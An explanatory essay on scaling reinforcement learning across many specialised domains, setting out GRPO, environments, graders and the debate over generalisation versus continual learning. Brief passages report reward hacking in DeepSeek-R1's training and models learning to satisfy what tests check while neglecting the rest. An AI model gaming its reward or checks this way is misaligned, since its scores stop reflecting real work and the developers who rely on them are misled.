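# Reinforcement learning across hundreds of specialised domains as a way to improve AI models

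## How reinforcement learning on language models works, and how it spread beyond mathematics and code

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers used it on chess, Go and simulated robots before they applied it to large language models. Since late 2024 it has become one of the main ways AI developers improve those models, first on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and later on web browsing, spreadsheets, customer support and finance. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) expected laboratories to extend it to "hundreds of specialized domains" and get significantly better models as a result. People in the field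 disagree about how much better. Much of the disagreement is about what a model gains from one scored attempt and what has to exist before anyone can score it.

### The training loop

RL starts from a pre-trained model, which a developer has trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and, increasingly, images and audio. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives 30 trillion pre-training tokens for the larger of its two models and 48 trillion for the smaller. A pre-trained model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any document, but its training objective doesn't measure whether it has completed a task. Many developers then add some supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, so that its first attempts at a task have some chance of success.

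In each step of RL, the developer draws a batch of prompts, each of which sets a task. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A grader gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the better rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones, and the next step starts with the slightly altered model.

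"Better" needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, gets one from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself, which estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, dropped the second network and compared each rollout with the others in its own group. The paper named this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *r*, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

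$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, with a large push up for each correct rollout and a smaller push down for each wrong one. Eight is a realistic group size, which *RLAnything* (2026) used to train a model that operates a desktop computer.

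When the grader scores only the final outcome, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout. The update therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as well as the step that solved the problem, and only comparison across many rollouts separates the two. DeepSeek's full formula also removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in a single update, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

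If all eight rollouts succeed, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model then gets no information about which attempt to prefer. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a modification of GRPO, lists this as a weakness of the method on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Xiaomi's training system filters out such groups.

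Because of this, the pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts, limits which tasks are practical for training. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 rollouts has only about a 28% chance of containing a success. A group of 64 has about a 73% chance but takes four times the compute. RL can strengthen a behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, but it has no success to reinforce if the model never scores.

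The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also has a side effect: it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly every rollout passes or nearly every one fails. If one rollout in eight succeeds instead of two, the successful rollout has an advantage of +2.65. Without the division, its advantage would rise only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.875.

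The basic training loop has stayed the same, but its steps have become much larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes steps of 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. Xiaomi also uses 16 rollouts per prompt, but with 1,568 prompts per step, which makes about 25,000 rollouts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion training tokens. For Xiaomi's larger model, producing the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

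### Environments, tasks and graders

A mathematics problem needs little more than a question and an answer key, but most other work also needs something for the model to act on. Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files, programs or a simulated website. A task is a prompt that states an objective, paired with a grader that checks whether, or how far, the model met it. Some people call a single task with its files an environment.

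In one kind of coding task, the model has to repair a software repository with failing tests. The environment contains the project's files from before the repair, an operating system, and tools to edit and run code. The prompt describes the fault, and the grader runs the tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives tasks like this from changes that programmers proposed on the code-hosting site GitHub. It accepts a grader only if the grader fails the buggy version, passes the repaired one, and runs the code to decide, because a script that only searches the files for the expected text would also tell the two versions apart. Setting up a repository takes fairly little work, so a coding environment often serves only one task.

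Developers have to build a convincing Excel clone before they can train a model on it, but the clone can then support hundreds of tasks. In a typical task, the model has to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table that shows revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

The third example is a whole company, a fictional retailer of computer parts built by the data company Surge AI and described in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The retailer has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranty policies and support tickets, and the model acts on them through 23 tools. In one task from *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested various models, a product recall requires a list of the customers who ordered a certain motherboard in August 2025 and whose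 orders have one of three statuses. The model has to look up the product's identifier, use it to search the orders, and return the customers' names. Two weaker models skipped the first step and typed the product's name into the field for the identifier.

Other simulated firms also include correspondence and colleagues. The technology company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with internal emails, financial records and performance reviews, according to *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a summary of The Atlantic's reporting by the radio station WOWO. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, language models play the employees whom the model under test must consult. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) took this firm as its starting point.

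No answer key can determine whether a reply to a customer is good, so the Corecraft grader is a language model that checks the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote for the task. One criterion might require the reply to point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The reward is the fraction of criteria that the reply meets. If one rollout in a group meets four criteria out of five and another meets two, they have different advantages even though neither would count as a pass. A rubric can therefore provide a training signal on tasks where an all-or-nothing grader would return only zeros. However, the reward depends on another model's judgement, which is less reliable than a test suite.

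Two tasks in the same environment can differ greatly in difficulty. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that in a calendar environment, also by Turing, models succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the prompt included the exact calendar identifiers and roughly 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language.

### From human preferences to office work

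Developers first used RL on language models to make them follow instructions and suit their users. Mehta and colleagues trace this work from PPO to InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. People ranked alternative answers, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those preferences, and then used PPO to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Barber and Denain note that people in the field tend to put this work in a separate category, because it involved less tool use and less building of environments. The training loop was much the same, with the reward model as the grader.

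Early results in mathematics set the pattern. *DeepSeekMath* trained a small model, of 7 billion parameters, on about 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts for each. Its score on the MATH set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. A learned reward model still scored the rollouts. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1 made verifiable rewards central. Barber and Denain date the current wave from o1's training on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI produced o1 by applying RL to its earlier GPT-4o, and that the gains were greatest in fields where answers can be checked.

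In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* publicly described such a recipe. To make a first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pre-trained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct results and the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of doing so. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples and brought back preference reward models for general requests. It used the preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because longer use led to reward hacking, in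 which the model earned high scores without giving better answers.

The range of tasks widened during 2025. OpenAI's o3 could zoom in on part of a photograph, run a calculation and continue reasoning with the result. According to Patel and AJ, Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen-3 in more than 20 domains, using rule-based checks for some tasks and language-model judges for others. Computer use came next, and it brought problems that mathematics didn't have. A model that clicks through real websites runs into captchas and anti-bot scripts, and a single task can take hours.

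Office work is the latest addition. Barber and Denain's interviewees named "enterprise workflows" (expense reports, customer databases, slides) as a major area of growth, while one of them thought that mathematics might be shrinking. The market has moved the same way. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the data supplier Scale AI said that almost half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments, and the chief executive of Halluminate, a nine-person start-up that simulates financial work, said that four of the five large American laboratories with closed models were paying customers. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes another start-up with a similar business. *MiniCorp* (2026) simulates a whole e-commerce company run by AI agents, partly to generate the long-running business records that real firms keep private.

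These signs of what laboratories are buying come largely from the sellers, and they do not establish that the training works. Models have much room to improve on Halluminate's own test, where the best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on 88 tasks modelled on real private-equity deals.

### What "hundreds of domains" could mean

A domain is a field of work whose tasks share knowledge, tools and standards of success, such as accounting or web navigation. A large number of environments does not imply a large number of domains. Chen and colleagues built 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 repositories in many programming languages, all in software engineering. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on Xiaomi's previous generation of models, describes training a coding agent across about 120,000 environments, also within one domain. One environment can also span several domains.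 Ritchie and colleagues note that their simulated retailer could support tasks in recruiting, marketing and social media management as well as customer support.

Developers also disagree on how large a domain is. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) mentions "more than 150 simulated API domains". An API is the interface through which one program calls another, so a domain in this sense is closer to a software product than to a profession. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates a set of tools and a matching database structure from the definition of a domain. A developer could use such a pipeline to reach 500 domains by writing 500 definitions, and still have no task that an accountant or a nurse would recognise as their work. At the other extreme, *MiMo-V2.6* sorts all its environments into four domains: code, general, visual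 and cyber.

On the narrowest reading, training across hundreds of domains is already close. Patel and AJ probably meant something larger. Their forecast comes right after their account of Qwen-3's 20 or so domains, which suggests domains of about that size and at least ten times as many of them. If those domains are fields of work, each new one needs its own realistic tools, its own tasks that the model can sometimes but not always do, and a grader that reflects what competent people in that field would accept.

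## The view that training on enough domains will produce general ability

The most optimistic people in this debate expect a model that has practised a wide enough range of tasks to become good at work it has never practised. They treat each environment as one sample from that range. Building realistic tools, tasks and graders for hundreds of fields is a poor use of effort if each set improves a model only in its own field.

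Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the case in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. (The SemiAnalysis forecaster is a different Patel.)

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-1 and GPT-2

Amodei supports this view with the history of pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on roughly a billion words of fiction. The model got better at predicting fiction, but this carried over poorly to other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI used a broad scrape of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalise. Amodei, who was there, remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern by doing a crude linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

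Amodei thinks RL is going through the same change that pre-training did. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of task. On this view, a spreadsheet environment serves the same purpose as another web page in a pre-training corpus, and developers don't need an environment for every skill. Amodei was answering Patel's objection that a model with a human-like ability to learn wouldn't need special training to use Excel.

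The comparison rests on a hypothesis that Amodei wrote down in 2017 and called the "big blob of compute". He thinks progress depends on the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and enough numerical stability to keep training running. He thinks clever new methods matter little, and that RL has a suitable objective whether the reward comes from a mechanical check or from somebody's judgement.

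Edward Sun, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a narrower claim. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* that a developer can reliably train a model to do a task better if someone can grade that task. Even if this is true in every field, developers might still have to build a new environment for each one.

Amodei also says that RL scales as regularly as pre-training did. Other companies have published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, and he reports the same pattern at Anthropic for "a wide variety of RL tasks", though he gave no figures. Log-linear means that each equal gain in score takes the same multiple of training, so if ten times as much training lifts a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes ten times as much again. The contest results cover the kind of task the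 model had practised, so they don't show whether it also improved in other domains, such as tax law.

His other empirical claim, which is more relevant here, is that skills already carry over substantially from work that a grader can verify to work that it can't. This is why he is almost certain that AI will reach his "country of geniuses in a data center", a large population of systems with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners. He puts the chance at 90% within ten years. Apart from shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, his remaining doubt is about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If that doubt proves justified, models would master everything verifiable but only part of the rest. Amodei didn't describe the evidence for the carry-over of skills, so for now the claim rests on the word of someone who can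 see unpublished results and whose company benefits if people believe him.

Amodei does not expect training to supply everything a job requires. A model can read about a particular company or codebase in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A million tokens of text would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei describes learning from context as weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job, but he thinks it may be enough when combined with broad training.

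### Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment"

Three former members of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate all work done on computers, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize sells RL environments to leading laboratories, and its investors include Dwarkesh Patel. Its founders therefore have a commercial interest in the claim that laboratories need far more environments, but they stated it precisely enough to check.

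In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, the founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), use GPT-3 as their precedent. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a pre-trained model separately for each narrow task. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The founders think RL is still at the earlier stage, and that models trained with it break down outside their training settings. They expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. A month earlier, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) had called RL's poor generalisation "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". Amodei was more optimistic about how well models already generalise, but he also proposes broader training.

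Barnett and colleagues estimate how much data this would take by measuring tasks in the time that a person would need to do them. They put DeepSeek-R1's training set at roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, at five minutes each:

$$600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

These are years without sleep. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would be 25 years of one person's work. They estimate that the RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). A budget comparable to the pre-training of a frontier model in 2025 would be about 6 × 10²⁶, or a thousand times as much. If the number of rollouts per task and the number of passes through the data stay the same, task-time grows in proportion:

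$$5.7 \text{ years} \times \frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{23}} \approx 6{,}000 \text{ years}$$

They round this to the order of 10,000 years. For comparison, they estimate people would need tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text.

The inputs to this estimate are uncertain. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, was trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which is at most about 333,000 distinct questions. Using that number would nearly halve the estimate. The calculation also assumes a constant amount of compute per minute of human task-time. A model that needs ten times as much compute per token would use up the same budget on a tenth of the task-time. Such an estimate can give little more than an order of magnitude, and the essay says it has little data on how future runs will be set up. The calculation also covers only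 how many tasks would use a given amount of compute. The essay relies on the precedent of GPT-3 to argue that a model trained on those tasks would generalise.

### Replication training

Nobody can write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose using software, which already exists in bulk. In replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to rebuild the program or one of its features. The grader checks whether the copy behaves identically to the original. They would start with small command-line tools for obscure encryption algorithms and move up to websites, professional software and games. To copy a tool with 10,000 lines of code, a model has to follow long instructions exactly, detect its own earlier mistakes, and keep working when the result merely looks good enough, which current models often fail to do.

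The proposal for replication training acknowledges that thorough tests take substantial engineering, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software except when they move it to another system or replace an old one. It also says that replication training would probably not be enough to automate all work, because a model could become very good at building software from a precise specification and remain a poor manager or planner in other fields. This last limitation matters most for a theory of general ability, because replication could supply an enormous number of tasks, but nearly all of them would be in one domain, software.

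Having models copy things other than software widens the range of tasks. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, a set of tasks in which the model has to replicate a scientific paper. They argue that replication resembles open-ended research, because papers leave out details that the replicator has to work out by forming and testing hypotheses. Grading is less exact than with software because a paper has no reference program to match, so their reward comes from automatically generated rubrics.

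Mechanize has since tried a replication task on frontier models. Its engineer Stephen Yang described the test in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a Mechanize discussion recorded in 2026. Models had 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld Nintendo console, and could compare their work with a perfect reference emulator by running any game on it. Their emulators usually started games correctly and then went wrong during play. Most models had tested their work only by letting a game start, without pressing any buttons, and none had played one. Yang said the strongest models could write the code well enough but lacked the habit of using a program as its users would. Their extensive training on coding tasks evidently hadn't given them this habit. The result supports Mechanize's complaint that RL generalises poorly today, but it doesn't show whether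 thousands of replication tasks would instil the habit, or whether the habit would carry over to anything else.

### Web text and built tasks

People compared RL on many tasks with the GPT models well before anyone used it to train language models for office work. DeepMind's XLand agents learned from program-generated tasks in a simulated world, and *Proposal*, a forum post about scaling laws for RL generalisation, mentions the parallels that readers drew with GPT. The post also notes that problem complexity varies in RL in a way that it doesn't in language modelling. A language model can learn from almost any page of text, but GRPO gets no learning signal from a task on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails.

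Web text also had the great advantage of already existing. Millions of people had written it for their own reasons, so nobody had to design its variety. Hand-written test suites for agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes as enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. The 6,000 years in Mechanize's estimate come to about 50 million hours, or more than six million eight-hour tasks. The 807,693 coding environments that Chen and colleagues generated would cover about an eighth of that if each held eight hours of work.

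Developers can generate tasks automatically, but the variety of the tasks then depends on the generator. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* considers a set of ten million generated exercises. It warns that if the exercises aren't realistic, the agent "only learns how to solve your labs", and that if they aren't diverse, it gets the same lesson repeatedly.

By August, Mechanize's founders were putting more weight on quality. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that a laboratory would soon spend about $2,400 of compute on each task over its lifetime, and argued that saving money on the task would waste that compute. They assumed 64 rollouts per task and attributed that number to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16, which would lower the estimate to $600. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would prefer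 quality to quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task. At $2,400 each, six million tasks would cost over $14 billion, so it would be hard to combine the June essay's volume with the August essay's prices.

Pre-training and RL also differ in how they score a model. In pre-training, the next word is already in the document, so the same objective works for poems and tax returns, and nobody has to define what makes either one good. RL always trains the model to increase its reward, but someone has to define success in each domain. A test suite for a code repository, for example, can't be used to grade a legal memo. Replication training avoids this problem wherever there is an original to match, which is a large part of its appeal.

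Bad data also seems to do more damage in RL than in pre-training. In the Mechanize discussion, Erdil says that adding junk web text to pre-training often improves a model. But if the tests for an RL task require a detail that the prompt never mentions, the model learns to guess what the tests check and to neglect whatever they don't measure. Adding more environments with the same flaw would strengthen this habit.

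GPT-2's success can't be credited to the breadth of its training data alone, because the model was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and was trained on far more text. This precedent from pre-training is a good reason to try broad RL, but it is weak evidence of how many domains would be enough.

In *Echoverse*, a project on agents that operate computers, Microsoft's researchers, by contrast, expect to gain less from adding simulated applications than from repeatedly finding where a model fails and improving the applications they already have. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that training on twelve detailed simulations raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 36.5% to 67.1%, within fourteen points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Twelve good environments can evidently improve a small model a lot, but this result doesn't show how much a thousand equally good ones would add.

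### What would count against the view

If the view is right, a model's scores in domains it never trained on should rise as developers add other domains, even when the total number of tasks and the compute stay fixed. If accounting scores instead jump when a laboratory adds accounting environments but barely move when it adds fifty other fields, then developers are improving the model one field at a time, and the comparison with GPT-2 does not hold.

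The demand for environments should eventually change too. GPT-3 made separate fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks, and a similar advance in RL would let a model learn an unfamiliar accounting package from its manual and a few examples. If a laboratory still has to commission a clone of each new program years from now, after training on thousands of others, it won't have made that advance. Experts could test Amodei's claim about unverifiable work by comparing novels or research plans a model wrote before and after RL on checkable tasks, without knowing which version wrote which. Outsiders would find all these tests difficult to run because they rarely know what a commercial model was trained on.

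In February 2026, Amodei expected AI to do software engineering from end to end within one or two years, and he gave roughly even odds that the country of geniuses would arrive within one to three years. Missing those dates by a wide margin would count against his view, but meeting them wouldn't show that broad training had produced general ability, since better pre-training or direct training on enough valuable tasks might also explain the progress.

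Mechanize has become less confident about one of its predictions. In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues expected richer environments to eventually produce models that learn from their successes and failures in the real world, as people do. About a year later, in the Mechanize discussion, Erdil still thought that only very broad and diverse data makes models generalise. But he called the way models handle memory a fundamental obstacle to replacing human workers, and said he didn't know how to resolve it.

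## The view that domain-by-domain training reveals a missing ability to learn

Erdil's worry about memory is close to the sceptics' main argument, which Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel is confused by people who expect human-level AI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about scaling up RL. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, it is pointless to train them beforehand to use Excel and web browsers, because they could learn these at work. If they won't, human-level AI is not close. He counts AI as human-level if it can fully automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

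Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, so the model loses whatever it works out during a session unless someone saves it as text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel has invested in Mechanize, so he is arguing against his own financial interest.

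### Jobs made of local tasks

Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable. The training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task in the same laboratory would need its own training pipeline. A human assistant can learn both tasks from a few explanations and corrections.

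Patel believes that people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and context they picked up at work, and that these things differ from person to person and day to day. On this view, no list of trained skills could automate even one job. He doesn't measure how much work is like this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel's earlier essay, from June 2025, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Mowshowitz suspects that most hours of white-collar work are much less bespoke, and that Patel's own job is harder to automate than most.

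Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who partly attributes the continuing rise in benchmark scores to the billions of dollars that developers spend on doctors and other experts. These experts write questions, example answers and reasoning for the very abilities that the benchmarks test. A higher score in medicine may then mean that a developer bought medical training data, and it is little evidence of progress in fields where nobody bought such data.

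Robotics is Patel's clearest example of the same problem. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice, so he concludes that the learning algorithm is the limitation rather than the hardware. Without a better one, developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human operator has already spent decades handling objects.

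### What Sutton said

When Patel raised his objection about Excel with Amodei, he presented it as a paraphrase of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, though he didn't know whether Sutton would agree with it.

Sutton's remarks in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* support part of it. His "big world hypothesis" is that people become useful at work by encountering their particular part of the world, including the preferences of the people around them, and that nobody can anticipate all of this and build it into a system in advance. He came closer to Patel's version in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he called synthetic training data a big mistake because any simulation is tiny compared with the world and can't reproduce what is in other people's minds. That would apply to the simulated companies in which language models play the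 colleagues. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Sutton's former student Khurram Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they differed from the road, and that an agent should build and correct its own. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to make such agents.

Sutton also made a much stronger claim to Patel: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He thinks that models do well on new problems because researchers adjust the training until they do. In his view, the training algorithm finds some solution to its training problems, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work elsewhere. If a problem has only one solution, he doesn't count finding it as generalisation. This definition makes his claim hard to refute with test scores. The claim also matters less to a developer, who benefits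 from an improvement in an untrained field whether the algorithm or the researchers' choice of tasks produced it.

Sutton concludes that language models are the wrong place to start because they have no goals of their own. Patel disagrees with that conclusion, and expects language models to reach human-level AI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton describes.

### Learning once and copying

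Even if models could learn on the job, training them beforehand might be cheaper. Once a developer trains a skill into the weights, every copy of the model has it, whereas a skill that one copy learns on the job may not reach the others. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, and he counts the sharing of knowledge between copies as one of AI's main advantages over people. But he argues that most jobs also require a lot of company-specific knowledge, and that AI has no robust way to acquire it.

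A rough calculation shows that each side is partly right. Suppose a model could learn a program perfectly by reading 50,000 tokens of instructions at the start of each session. At $5 per million tokens, this would add $0.25 to each session. Over 100 million sessions, the total would be $25 million, enough to pay for a very good training environment. For one laboratory's own slide-sorting task, which might come up 1,000 times, the total would be $250. Developers would therefore have reason to train widely used skills in advance even if their models were excellent learners, but they would not build an environment for the slide-sorting task.

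In August 2026, Patel himself gave another reason to keep common skills in shared weights. His *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek's V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. A large company could generate that much traffic for its own retrained copy, but one person with a fully personal copy might need over a hundred times as much compute for the same work.

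Copying favours learning from experience as well as training before release, though. Sutton would copy an agent that had learned from experience as the starting point for the next one, and he told Patel that this would be a huge saving.

### Automating the research first

Some people who expect rapid progress accept that RL on one skill after another is clumsy. They hope it will produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies could then discover how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds this very implausible because people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated researcher would have to solve it without a child's basic learning abilities.

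Two forecasters whom Mowshowitz quotes disagree with Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on continual learning arriving by the end of 2028, whereas Patel's date was 2032. Kokotajlo expects AI to become superhuman at programming first and then to speed up research, so that ideas that seem seven years away arrive much sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects AI research to be fully automated before models learn as efficiently as the best people do. He thinks developers can make up for inefficient learning with many environments, a lot of compute, and far more data than any person sees. He estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that training runs will soon use 10²⁷, the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes.

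A system can help design an ability it lacks, so Patel's incredulity doesn't settle the matter. Experiments on learning algorithms also produce scores, which makes them suitable for RL. The difficulty is deciding which experiments are worth running. If that takes judgement that people build over years of failed attempts, an automated researcher would be missing the same thing as an automated laboratory assistant.

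Patel also points out that laboratories buy environments that teach a consultant's skill with slides. Nobody needs that skill to automate AI research, so he concludes that laboratories expect their models to go on generalising poorly. But a laboratory may want good slides because customers pay for them, and it could recover the cost long before continual learning arrived. Amodei's reason for buying varied environments is that variety made GPT-2 general, and that would also explain the purchase.

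### Learning from context

Patel tested Amodei's hope that context could replace learning on the job by asking about his own video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei guessed that within one to three years a model could study the past interviews and the history of edits, question the staff, and do the job. He said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel replied that a codebase is a written record of what a newcomer has to learn, and that few other jobs have such a record.

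Context length is also a problem. Patel suggested that six months of experience might fill 10 million to 100 million tokens, ten to a hundred times the million-token context Amodei had in mind, and noted that users see models get worse as the context grows. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory to run them.

More fundamentally, Patel argues that some skills can't be passed on in writing. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each makes one attempt, writes notes for the next and leaves. He says no student will play well on the first try, however long the line is. Patel used this example in June 2025 and again in August 2026, when he still held that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it only passes notes between sessions.

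Mowshowitz doubts this, because a model's notes can run to millions of tokens and include programs, and a user can send the same model back to the same task as often as necessary. In another of Patel's examples, a model helping to draft an essay makes bad suggestions for about four paragraphs, improves once it has seen Patel's rewrites, and makes bad suggestions again in the next session. Mowshowitz would start each session by giving the model a collection of past rewrites. Greenblatt thinks that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that something other than learning on the job limits models on most useful work. An online essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, goes further and argues that context and memory can replace weight changes for most practical purposes, though the RL training loop it proposes is an untested sketch.

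The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing the instrument is a physical skill. Notes can record, with little loss, which clients want a phone call before an invoice. The macrophages are a harder case because the biologist may be unable to say exactly what she looks for, but she could still show a model several dozen labelled slides. Comparing the model's accuracy on her later slides with that of a new assistant who had seen the same labelled slides would test the disagreement better than either analogy.

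### Between the two outcomes

Patel's dilemma leaves out gradual progress, which he himself predicts. In the December essay, he compares continual learning with learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated and developers are still improving. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also expected major progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by 2030, though much knowledge work would still be beyond the models.

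If learning improves gradually like this, environments can be worth buying for years. Suppose that training in fifty fields gives a model half of what it needs in the fifty-first, and that it can get some of the rest from a firm's documents and a few corrected examples. A laboratory would still gain from training the model directly in that field if enough customers worked in it. The model would be useful in many jobs but able to take over few of them completely. Human-level AI might then be three years away or thirty, depending on how quickly the remaining gap closed, and we couldn't tell which from the size of the market for environments.

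Patel's argument about local tasks still holds despite this objection. No laboratory will build an environment for each one, so a model can do them only if broad training has prepared it well enough or if it learns them on the spot.

### What developers have released

In February 2026 Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, although he thought AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it. Six months later Patel still described continual learning as something that would work in the future.

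Some products already learn from use in a limited sense. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor updates the weights of two of its models, Tab and Composer, with data from its users. As he understands it, Cursor pools the data of thousands or millions of people and updates the model once on the whole batch. Updating a model on a single example tends to damage what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pooling avoids much of the damage, but it is a poor way to teach a model one person's requirements, because the biologist's corrections would be lost among everyone else's.

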